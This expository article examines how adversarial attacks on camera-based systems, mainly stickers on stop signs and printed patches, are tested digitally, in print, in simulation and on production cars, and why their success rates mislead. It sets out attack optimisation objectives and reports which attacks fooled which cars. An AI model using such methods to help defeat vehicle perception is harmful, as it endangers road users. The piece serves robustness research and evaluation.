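# What the gap between digital and physical tests teaches about the robustness of deployed AI

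## What a robustness test measures, from image file to public road

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving right answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. For systems that use a camera, such as driver assistance, surveillance and robot arms, the alteration can be a physical object, like a sticker on a road sign or a printed shirt. Researchers measure robustness by building such attacks and counting how often they succeed. Some add the attack to an image file, some print it and film it, and a few drive a car past it. The success rates often differ between these settings.

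Traffic signs provide the clearest example. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks that make a model miss a sign on four recent car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models whose internals the attacker did not know. On the cars, the average was 6.67%, because the attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack version, sign and car. The published rates also ranked the attacks in the wrong order. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, worked every time against one car's stop-sign function, while the attack with the highest, 89.8%, worked on none of the cars.

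### Attacks, detectors and success rates

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, often very slightly, to change a model's answer. In an example from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a person cannot see the change to a picture and still recognises the object, but the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose. With an adversarial patch, the attacker changes only one area, such as a sticker, but can change it as much as necessary. People can see the patch but may well mistake it for graffiti.

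Finding the right change is an optimisation problem. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives the right answers on a set of pictures. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture until the answer is wrong, which is easiest with a copy of the model. Two thirds of the attacks in *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving systems, assume full knowledge of the target, and only 9.3% assume none. Carmakers keep their models closed, so an attacker targeting a production car will usually try a transfer attack, which means building the attack on a public model and hoping it also works on the car.

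The model under attack in a car is typically an object detector. A classifier gives a whole picture one label, while a detector finds each object and reports a box and a label for it. YOLO v2, an older detector used in several of these studies, divides the picture into 361 cells and evaluates five boxes in each. For every box, it computes the probability of a stop sign and of each of 79 other kinds of object, then reports the boxes that pass a threshold. A hiding attack makes a system miss an object that is there, so to hide a stop sign it has to keep the stop-sign probability below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes. An appearing attack makes a system report an object that is not there, so it only has to get one box past the threshold.

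Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, wrote the hiding problem as a search for the sticker pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\text{boxes}}P(\text{stop sign}\mid x,\delta)\Big]$$

Minimising the last term hides the sign from the detector. This term is the highest stop-sign probability in any box, averaged over many pictures x that show the sign at different places and angles. The other two terms help the pattern work in the physical world. TV penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which weaken the attack at a distance, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The constant λ sets the weight given to smoothness.

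The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a trial. Eykholt and colleagues' 18.9% is 47 of 249 video frames, where success means that the detector reports no stop sign in the frame. The 100% on the car is three out of three drives, and a drive counts as a success if the car fails to display the sign before passing it.

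### One stop sign at five levels

Eykholt and colleagues attacked a real stop sign by sticking two printed rectangles on it, one near the top and one near the bottom. Other researchers have since remade the sign, so we can follow one attack through most of the levels of testing.

A digital test adds the attack directly to an image file, without using a camera. The stickers began at this level, as a pattern that the optimisation pasted into pictures of signs. Digital tests are cheap and exactly repeatable. The attacker also controls every pixel that reaches the model, which in a car would require control over the camera's data. The success rates that Eykholt and colleagues published all come from the next level up.

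In a printed-object test, researchers make the attack as a real object and film it, so the result also depends on the printer, the camera, the light and the changing size of the sign as the camera approaches. Eykholt and colleagues filmed their sign while approaching from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view. YOLO v2, the detector they had designed the stickers for, missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, which has a different design and was not used to optimise the stickers, missed it in 58.9% indoors and 18.9% outdoors. The miss rate was therefore 21.5 percentage points lower outdoors for YOLO v2 and 40 points lower for Faster R-CNN.

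Printing can also change which attack works best. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), researchers printed and scanned doctored ballots and found that the attacks that worked best on the image files were mostly different from those that worked best on paper. More faithful prints of the digital pattern were not associated with more successful attacks. Digital rankings may therefore be a poor guide to which attack to print.

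In both kinds of test, what the detector reports for one video frame has no effect on the next. In a closed-loop test, run in simulation or on real hardware, the system's actions change what it sees next. The test also covers everything between the detector and the wheels, which in a self-driving car means a tracker, then a planner that decides to stop and a controller that brakes. The tracker links detections from successive frames into one lasting object, so that a few missed frames do not erase it.

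Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested the stickers this way in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They remade the sign, stood it at the roadside, filmed it from 45 m down to 4 m, and fed the detection rates at each distance into a simulated car. The attack had a 71.2% success rate against the detector, but the simulated car stopped for the sign in all 30 runs, ten each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the tracker always picked up the sign while the car still had room to stop.

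The 71.2% miss rate is an average over nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 never detected even the untouched sign from more than 20 m away. The untouched sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is 66.4%, so distance accounts for most of the attack's apparent success. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 m, to 90.0% between 5 and 10 m and to 58.2% between 4 and 5 m. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake, so it would have to start braking before it reached the range where the stickers reduced detection.

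Few attack papers test the complete driving system. Of the attacks listed in a table in *SoK*, nearly all were evaluated on a single component, but most were not evaluated on the complete system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a reason to run closed-loop tests on hardware. Simulation and hardware tests still provide different evidence, because a simulated car lacks the delays and sensor faults of a real one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish between simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests (real components connected to a simulated world) and physical trials.

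A production-system test uses a product as sold, with all the maker's software around the model. Outsiders cannot inspect that software, and it can affect the result considerably. Three of the four cars in the study by Wang, Xie and colleagues, for example, keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. The attack tested on those cars was the 2018 method with newly computed stickers, one version built on YOLO v5 and one on Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN version hid the stop sign from one car in all three drives, but neither version hid it from the other car that recognises stop signs.

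The top level is the field record, data on what happened to systems in ordinary public use. It adds exposure, meaning how often people attempt attacks and by what means. The section on real-world evasion in NIST's taxonomy covers face recognition, phishing pages and malware, but not road signs. Its cases look rather different from the laboratory ones. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including by people wearing masks or using pictures of someone else. Attackers who got phishing pages past a commercial detector had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. The absence of road signs is weak evidence of safety, because attacks on them could have happened without anyone noticing.

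### Two directions of error

The same test result can overstate the danger for one deployed system and understate it for another. The 71.2% overstates the danger for a car whose tracker and planner behave like the simulated ones. The 18.9% was far too low a forecast for the car that missed the sign all three times, and too high for the car that displayed it every time.

Researchers speak of overestimating both attacks and robustness, which makes it easy to confuse tests that overstate the danger with tests that understate it. A test that overestimates how often an attack will work overstates the danger, while one that overestimates how well the system will hold up understates it. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write that high scores on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, "overstate robustness". Two models with scores above 90% fell to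 0% once testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. LIBERO therefore understates the danger, as do many tests of defences. NIST describes a history of researchers publishing defences that they had tried only against weak attacks, and of stronger attacks then breaking them.

Leaving out part of the system can make a test overstate or understate the risk. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that night-time surveillance often combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one, so a result from the ordinary camera alone may misstate the risk "in either direction". The test overstates the danger if a patch hides a person from the ordinary camera but not the thermal one. But an attacker can also make clothing that works on both cameras, and a test of one camera would not reveal that.

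### When the output is movement

A robot arm raises a further difficulty because its errors change what its cameras see next. A policy is the program, usually a trained model, that chooses a robot's actions, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa write a VLA as a function $\pi(A_t\mid o_t)$, where the observation $o_t$ holds the current images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and $A_t$ is a chunk of future actions that the robot carries out before it queries the model again. A detector that misses a sign in one frame of a video doesn't affect the next frame, but a VLA that closes the gripper a centimetre to the left may tip over a cup, and the next image then shows the result.

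Most VLAs learn by imitating human demonstrations, which rarely include tipped cups. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how small errors carry a robot into states unlike those in its training data, where its errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the policy acts on its own. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that on some seemingly benign control tasks with continuous actions, a simple imitating policy's error grows exponentially with the number of steps. With discrete outputs, such as a language model's words, it grows at most polynomially. The exponential growth is a worst case, and the same paper found that predicting actions in chunks reduced the problem in practice. Fresh images also give a policy a chance to correct its errors.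 An attack that shifts one movement by a known amount may therefore cause a dropped cup or no failure at all. To find out which, a tester has to count rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task.

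## Why a success rate can change between the test and the deployed system

An attack success rate estimates a probability that can't be observed directly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities, and that researchers often don't define the probability they are estimating. The paper is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests, but its argument applies equally to stickers on road signs. The probability depends on which attacks are used, under what conditions, and what counts as success. A test and a deployed system usually differ in at least one of these respects, and simple arithmetic often shows how much the difference changes the success rate.

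### The mix of conditions

Suppose that an attack succeeds in 90% of trials in sunshine, 50% under cloud and 10% at night. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) A tester who works only on sunny days will report 90%. If the deployed system spends 20% of its time in sunshine, 50% under cloud and 30% at night, the rate in use is

$$0.2\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.5+0.3\times 0.1=0.46$$

The attack and the system are the same in the test and in deployment. The overall success rate is a weighted average, $R=\sum_c w_c r_c$, where $r_c$ is the success rate in condition $c$ and $w_c$ is the share of trials in that condition.

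Software engineers call the weights an operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the same sum to estimate how often a deployed classifier will make mistakes. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate in each cell, and weight it by the probability that the next input falls there. Their demonstration needs 62,500 cells for inputs that are points in a square, so the method is hard to scale to photographs. It also assumes that the available data are a random sample from real operation. They warn that this may be false, because developers tend to collect balanced data so that the model learns every category. In the weather example, a balanced test with equal numbers of sunny, cloudy and night-time trials would give 50%, which is close to 46% only by luck.

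Reweighting can correct a test only for conditions that the tester measured. If the tester ran no night-time trials, the night-time success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the overall rate anything from 43% to 73%. The same problem applies to robot tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's true performance as an average over the real environments it will work in. A tester estimates that average from independent samples of those environments, and a laboratory bench provides only one sample, however many rollouts take place on it.

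An attacker can choose some of the weights. A sticker left on a sign for a year is exposed to the full mix of weather and succeeds 46% of the time, while an attacker who uses a patch only on sunny days succeeds 90% of the time. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes an attack with this kind of control, in which pedestrians wear T-shirts printed with an adversarial patch. The attack depends on several of them standing close together, so they can switch it off by moving apart. They can also match their walking speed to the car's to stay in view longer. Against attackers like these, the highest success rate in any condition matters more than the average.

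The 6.67% average that Wang, Xie and colleagues measured on production cars is also a weighted average, with equal weight on all 30 combinations of attack version, sign and car. Both successful combinations involved one car's stop-sign function, which was tested against six attack versions, so the average for that function is 33.3%. An attacker who knew to use one of the two successful versions would have succeeded in every run against it. The same measurements therefore give a success rate of 6.67%, 33.3% or 100%, depending on which cars, signs and attackers we consider.

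### Systems that keep a sign in memory

Three of the four tested cars store every sign they detect. To hide a sign from one of these cars, an attack has to succeed at every point where the car could otherwise detect the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, needs to succeed only once because the car then stores the false sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector first finds an untouched sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time in which the car can detect and store a sign. The car travels $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach contains $m=d/(vt)$ segments, each of which gives the car one chance to store the sign. They use $f_j$, the attack's success rate over the video frames in segment $j$, as the probability that the attack succeeds in that segment. A hiding attack has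 to succeed in every segment, so its probability of success is $f_1 f_2\cdots f_m$. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its probability of success is $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m)$.

Researchers usually measure success in distance bands of their own choosing, such as every 5 m, and these rarely match the car's segments. If there are $n$ equal bands, each contains $m/n$ segments. Using a band's rate $f^i$ for every segment inside it gives the published formulas, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

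$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f^{i}_{\mathrm{HA}}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f^{i}_{\mathrm{AA}}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, the hiding attack succeeds with probability $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, and the appearing attack with probability $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%. Five segments is realistic because the cars could store a sign within one second and a sign typically stays in view for two to five seconds. When both attacks have the same success rate in each segment, the appearing attack always does at least as well as the hiding attack, because succeeding in every segment is one way of succeeding in at least one. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove this formally.

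When the rates differ between segments, the average can be very misleading. An attack that always succeeds in the far half of the approach and never in the near half averages 50%, but it never works as a hiding attack and always works as an appearing attack. Real attacks can be nearly this uneven. Against the detector it was built for, the 2018 sticker method hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames over 30 m. It succeeded in almost every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 m, so its SysHA is only 6.6%. A 2019 attack called SIB averaged 87.1% and never fell below 56.6% in any band, so its SysHA is much higher, at 45.1%.

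The formulas can also reverse a comparison. The work that introduced SIB contains both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. Measured by frames against the original target model, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often. At the system level, the appearing attack succeeded more often, at 87.6% against 45.1%. The same work proposed nesting one pattern inside another to make appearing attacks work over a wider range of distances. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added this to the 2018 method, the average success rate over frames rose from under 70% to over 80%. But SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the car needs to detect a sign only once and the simpler pattern already achieved that in nearly every case.

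These results depend on the car's memory rule. If a car instead reacts only to signs it has detected in all five segments, the two formulas swap. With a 50% success rate in each segment, hiding attacks then succeed 96.9% of the time and appearing attacks 3.1%. In several of the tests in *Dynamic Deception*, the model frequently detected a false stop sign but the car did not stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work, but the result suggests that appearing attacks may not always be easier than hiding attacks.

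### Are the segments independent?

Multiplying the segment rates is correct only if the outcomes are independent, meaning that success in one segment does not change the chance of success in the next. Wang, Xie and colleagues do not state this assumption, which is doubtful because the car has the same camera and model throughout an approach and sees the same sticker in much the same light. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car that brakes for objects on the road, and describes the sensor data in successive frames as "certainly not independent".

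If success were perfectly correlated across the same five segments at 50%, the attack would succeed in every segment on half of all approaches and fail in every segment on the other half. Each segment's rate would still be 50%, but the hiding attack and the appearing attack would now both succeed 50% of the time, and the gap of 93.8 percentage points would disappear. If every approach instead included at least one success and one failure, the rates would be 0% for the hiding attack and 100% for the appearing attack. The segment rates alone therefore show only that the hiding attack succeeds between 0% and 50% of the time and the appearing attack between 50% and 100%. If successes tend to occur together, which seems more likely, SysHA understates the danger and SysAA overstates it.

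Independence is least plausible when the car can store a sign very quickly, which is also when the formula gives its lowest values. In another invented example, a car approaches a sign from 30 m away at 30 mph, and a hiding attack succeeds in half the frames throughout. If the car needs one second to store a sign, SysHA is 21%. It falls to 4.5% at half a second and to about one in five million at a tenth of a second. But the car travels only 1.3 m in a tenth of a second, and two views of a sign from 1.3 m apart are nearly the same picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not know $t$ exactly, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

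Vaicenavicius and colleagues deal with uncertainty about how errors are related by basing the assumption on the claim being argued. Someone arguing that a car is safe should assume the worst dependence, under which the chance of missing an object on every look equals the smallest miss rate for any single look. Someone arguing that the car is unsafe can assume independence, which favors the car. If a car has five looks at an object and a 10% miss rate on each, its chance of missing the object every time is one in ten under the worst dependence and one in 100,000 under independence. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, calls for an explicit "linking expression" between errors in single frames and dangerous sequences of errors. The expression may differ between conditions, because conditions can change how errors in successive frames are related.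 SysHA is one such expression, and it assumes independence.

### What a failed attack leaves open

The calculations so far take the attack as given, but an attacker can look for a better one. Write $r(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$, $A$ for all the attacks that an attacker could carry out, and $T$ for the ones that a tester tried. Then

$$\max_{a\in T} r(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} r(a)$$

If a tester tries three attacks and they succeed 0%, 5% and 10% of the time, the best possible attack succeeds at least 10% of the time. These results don't rule out a fourth attack that succeeds 80% of the time.

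One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even if later attacks fail. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use attacks as an "existence proof" in this way, without trying to measure a success rate. The proof applies only to the system attacked, so fooling a detector does not prove that the car using it will fail. A failed attack supports a weaker conclusion because it is evidence only about the attacks that the tester tried. This difference between what successes and failures show was central to a 2017 dispute about whether printed attacks could fool a moving camera.

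Researchers who test defences have learned not to assume that a defence is robust because an attack on it failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, and treats even their results as only an upper bound on robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) looked for possible weaknesses in each of thirteen published defences and designed attacks to exploit them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that nobody should consider a defence robust if it has been tested only against a fixed set of attacks.

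*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check whether a failed attack was too weak: modify the defended model so that it definitely has a weakness, then run the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure against the original model is poor evidence of robustness. If it finds the weakness, the original failure is stronger evidence, though a better attack might still exist.

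The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, in which the first method had 392 attempts at each harmful request and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. An attacker on a real road cannot easily make 392 attempts, since each new sticker takes time to print and put up and risks discovery. Similar stickers may also tend to fail together against the same car, in which case the attempts are not independent and 64% is too high.

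### How little three runs can rule out

Suppose that an attack fails in every one of $n$ runs. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which the result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For three runs the bound is 63%, and for five it is 45%. Zero successes in three drives is therefore compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. By the same reasoning, three successes in three drives show only that the true rate is at least 37%. The zero-success bound is a case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a safe default for pass-or-fail results because it is valid for any number of runs. For larger samples, $3/n$ approximates the bound well, so a tester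 needs about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran each combination three times, and the three runs always agreed. They write that they could not compute statistical significance for individual combinations because the results had no variance. This is a limitation of the textbook margin-of-error formula, which gives zero when every run has the same outcome. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval instead, which works with as few as three runs. If none of the three runs succeeds, the interval for the success rate is 0% to 56%.

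They also had a practical reason for stopping at three runs. Thirty runs of each test would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed during that time. More runs would have reduced the sampling error but mixed results from different lighting conditions.

The 84 failed runs from the 28 unsuccessful combinations can't be pooled to get a tighter bound of 3.5%, because the formula requires every run to have the same probability of success. The two combinations that succeeded every time show that this probability varies widely. Runs must also be independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to trained policies, meets this requirement by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for each run. Three drives past the same sticker on one afternoon sample only that afternoon's conditions, so even the 63% bound applies only to similar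 conditions.

Robot tests have the same weakness. *PhAIL* (2026) lists 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested VLAs on real robots. Most used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials a reported rate was based on. According to *RoboLab* (2026), when the true rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way with ten trials and about 10 with a hundred. *Physical AI* calculates that telling apart two policies with true success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each. It adds that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

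One of the 13 papers tested five objects three times each. Suppose an attack on a robot failed in all 15 trials of such a test. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 18%. If the outcome depends entirely on the object, the repeats add no information, so the effective sample size is five and the bound rises to 45%.

### Rate, ranking and failure pattern

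A test can give the wrong success rate and still be useful. Suppose an attack succeeds against two detectors 80% and 40% of the time in the laboratory, but 8% and 4% of the time on the road. The laboratory test overstates the success rate tenfold but ranks the detectors correctly, which is enough for a buyer choosing between them. A regulator deciding whether either detector is safe enough, however, needs the actual rate on the road.

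A test's ranking holds in use only if the change in conditions affects the candidates in similar ways. In the weather example, an attack that succeeds 60% of the time in all conditions does worse than the original attack in sunshine (60% against 90%) but better in the field (60% against 46%). Something similar may explain why the published rates for the three sign attacks, 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, ranked them in the wrong order. Those rates came from three papers with different set-ups. When Wang, Xie and colleagues measured all three attacks on the same six detectors over the same distances, the order reversed, to 42.6%, 38.9% and 35.7%. They had not yet applied the memory formula, so a common set-up was enough to change the ranking.

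Scoring errors can make one system look more vulnerable than another when both are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against two systems 50% of the time, and an automatic judge scores 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge mistakes failures for successes more often for one system than for the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The choice of measure can also change a ranking. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) ranked nine driving planners in simulation by how well they completed routes while obeying the signs. Ranking them by a conventional overall driving score gave an almost unrelated order, with a correlation of −0.20, while ranking them by how rarely they collided gave nearly the same order as the first ranking.

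The third thing a test may preserve is the failure pattern, meaning the conditions in which failures occur and how they are spaced in time. For example, two detectors might each find an object in 75 of 100 frames over five seconds. One misses every fourth frame, and a tracker can easily fill those gaps. The other misses 25 frames in a row, during which a car at 30 mph travels 17 m, more than its braking distance. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found this difference in simulated driving behind another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle in more frames prevented more collisions only up to about 75% of frames, and the length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

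An average success rate can be roughly right and still give the wrong idea of which cars fail and how often. On the six detectors, SysHA averaged 12.6% for the three sign attacks, far closer to the result on the cars than the published average was. From that average, a reader would expect every car to miss an attacked sign occasionally, but on the real cars, each attack either always worked on a given car model or never did. A manufacturer would improve the detector in general if all its cars failed occasionally, but would fix a single model if that model failed consistently.

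## Digital benchmarks compared with realistic images

Physical tests of attacks on traffic signs are slow, so they tend to be small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, reports 16 physical results for a new defence, from four models that each classified one attacked speed-limit sign at four distances. Digital tests can include thousands of signs, but many paste an attack patch onto an image without matching the sign's angle or lighting. In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a large digital test that matches both, and compared it with a simpler one.

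### How REAP renders a patch

REAP contains 14,651 real traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. Software found four reference points on each sign's outline, and the researchers checked the points by hand. These points determine how to tilt and stretch a flat patch so that it appears to lie on the sign.

A second step matches the light. White paint on a real sign usually looks grey in a photograph, and black paint looks lighter than pure black, so a patch pasted in at full contrast stands out. REAP replaces each pixel value $P$ in the patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

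$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

β is the 20th percentile of that sign's pixel values, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 20th percentile is 0.2 and the 80th is 0.6, the patch's black becomes 0.2 and its white becomes 0.6.

To check how realistic this method is, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, for 44 pairs in all. They then rendered the patch onto each photograph of the clean sign and compared it with the printed one. The root-mean-square error between the pixel values was 0.11. This check covered the patches' position and appearance, but not whether detectors miss the rendered and printed versions equally often. An attack's success rate depends on how often detectors miss the sign.

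The simpler test used one computer drawing of each type of sign, placed at random on a street photograph and rotated by up to 15 degrees. In both tests the attacker knew the detector's weights and made one patch for each of 11 types of sign, grouped by shape and size. Each trial used a sign that the detector recognised without the patch. The attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or assigned it to the wrong type once the patch was added.

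### Success rates on synthetic and realistic signs

Against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, a patch 10 inches square succeeded on 73.1% of synthetic signs but only 39.2% of realistic ones. Hingun and colleagues also tested a Faster R-CNN defended by adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it so that it learns to give the right answer anyway. The same size of patch succeeded against this detector on 43.9% of synthetic signs and 5.1% of realistic ones. They repeated the comparison with larger patches:

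| Patch size | Ordinary detector, synthetic signs | Ordinary detector, realistic signs | Defended detector, synthetic signs | Defended detector, realistic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 23.5% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 98.8% | 53.6% |

The synthetic test overstated the danger in every case and made the defence look much less useful. With the smallest patch, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by 40% on synthetic signs and 87% on realistic ones, though the gap is smaller in percentage points (29 against 34). With the largest patch, it lowered the success rate by 0.8 points on synthetic signs and 28.4 points on realistic ones. The synthetic attack was so strong that it defeated both detectors nearly every time, so the test could not reveal the defence's benefit. A developer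 who ran only the synthetic test would have concluded that adversarial training was useless against large patches.

Lighting accounts for part of the gap. Removing the relighting step from REAP raised the small patch's success rate by 14 points against Faster R-CNN and 23 points against YOLOF, another detector. Geometry mattered less, as measured by average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false reports. Leaving out the relighting lowered the two detectors' scores under attack by about 14 and 17 points. Moving and scaling the patch without tilting it to match the sign lowered them by only about 3 and 1.

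Hingun and colleagues write that the lighting result explains why synthetic tests overestimate success rates, but it seems to explain less than half of the gap between the two tests, which was 34 points for Faster R-CNN and 50 for YOLOF. Another likely cause is that the synthetic test used the same drawing of a sign to make the patch and to test it, changing only the background and position. A patch in REAP has to work on every photographed sign of its type, including signs that are faded, distant or partly hidden.

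### Which signs were most vulnerable?

In *REAP*, Hingun and colleagues found no clear relationship between success rates on synthetic and realistic signs, and concluded that the synthetic test did not identify the signs that most need protection. Against YOLOF, for example, the small patch succeeded on 100% of synthetic signs for seven of the 11 types, so the synthetic test could not show which of the seven was most vulnerable. On realistic signs, the rates for those seven types ranged from 25.4% for circles to 89.0% for small diamonds.

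"Not predictive" is too strong for these figures. The rank correlation between the two tests, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the orders are unrelated, is 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF. In both tests, upside-down triangles and large diamonds were the hardest types to attack. The synthetic test could identify the safest signs but not the most vulnerable ones, because too many types were at or near 100%.

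Sign size probably explains some of the variation in success rates on realistic signs. A 10-inch patch covers about 23% of a small rectangular sign and 6% of a large one, and its success rates against Faster R-CNN were 62.0% and 10.2%, respectively. On synthetic signs the rates were 100% and 84.8%, so the synthetic test showed much less of a difference that would matter to anyone deciding which signs to protect.

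The synthetic results also depended on arbitrary settings. For many types of sign, changing the range of rotations used to make the patch moved the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points. Two laboratories could therefore report very different rates for the same attack and detector.

### Reasons to doubt REAP's optimism

REAP is still a digital test, and its simple lighting model adjusts brightness and contrast but deliberately leaves hue unchanged. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), which tested printed patches, found that hue and brightness were both critical to their performance. Even after its researchers matched the digital conditions to the physical ones as closely as they could, the results differed. REAP's rates may be closer than the synthetic rates to those for printed patches, but the 44 photographed pairs can't show how close.

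The conclusion that patches are less dangerous than people thought also depends on patch size. Two 10 × 20 inch patches succeeded on 82.0% of realistic signs against the ordinary Faster R-CNN and 53.6% against the defended one. Hingun and colleagues point out that patches this large are conspicuous, but Eykholt and colleagues used patches of about the same size on their stop sign.

A more serious problem is the small number of attacks. The researchers used two methods, each with two optimisers, and all four combinations succeeded on 38% to 41% of realistic signs against Faster R-CNN. A better method could still exist, so they also let the attacker make a separate patch for each photographed sign, with exact knowledge of how the patch would appear in the image. The success rate against the defended Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%.

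The 16.0% would be an upper bound on what more realistic attackers could achieve only if the attack had found the best possible patch for each sign. Hingun and colleagues treat it as one because no real attacker could know the image in advance. But the attack required so much computation that they ran it for 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000, and they acknowledge that existing attack algorithms may be "far from optimal".

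DINO, a newer type of detector, also produced odd results after adversarial training. It missed 9.4% of signs without patches but only 1.2% of signs with a 10 × 20 inch patch. The researchers suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches. If it had learned to treat a patch as evidence of a traffic sign, its low miss rate might not extend to unfamiliar patches. When they covered the whole sign with a patch, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against the other five detectors but only 66% of the time against the defended DINO. The detector may have recognised signs by their outline, or the attack may have failed to find an effective pattern. Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the defended models are robust, but call for further research before anyone has full confidence in this.

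### Other attacks and other objects

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, covered many more attacks. It ran 23 published attacks in a driving simulator, under the same weather, distances and camera angles, against 48 detectors. Most of the tests involved people and vehicles. It measured success by how much an attack reduced the share of objects that a detector found. Most attacks on person detection had success rates below 20%, and the results fell short of those in the original papers. But some attacks on vehicle detection had success rates above 70%.

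These results support REAP's finding that success rates fall under more varied conditions, but the choice of detectors may also explain the lower rates. The attacks came from earlier papers and had often been optimised against older detectors, while Hingun and colleagues optimised theirs against the detector under test. Lian and colleagues suggest that both the newer detectors and the harder conditions lowered the rates. The vehicle attacks may have done better because their designers had optimised them for three-dimensional objects seen from many angles, whereas most attacks on person detection used flat patches.

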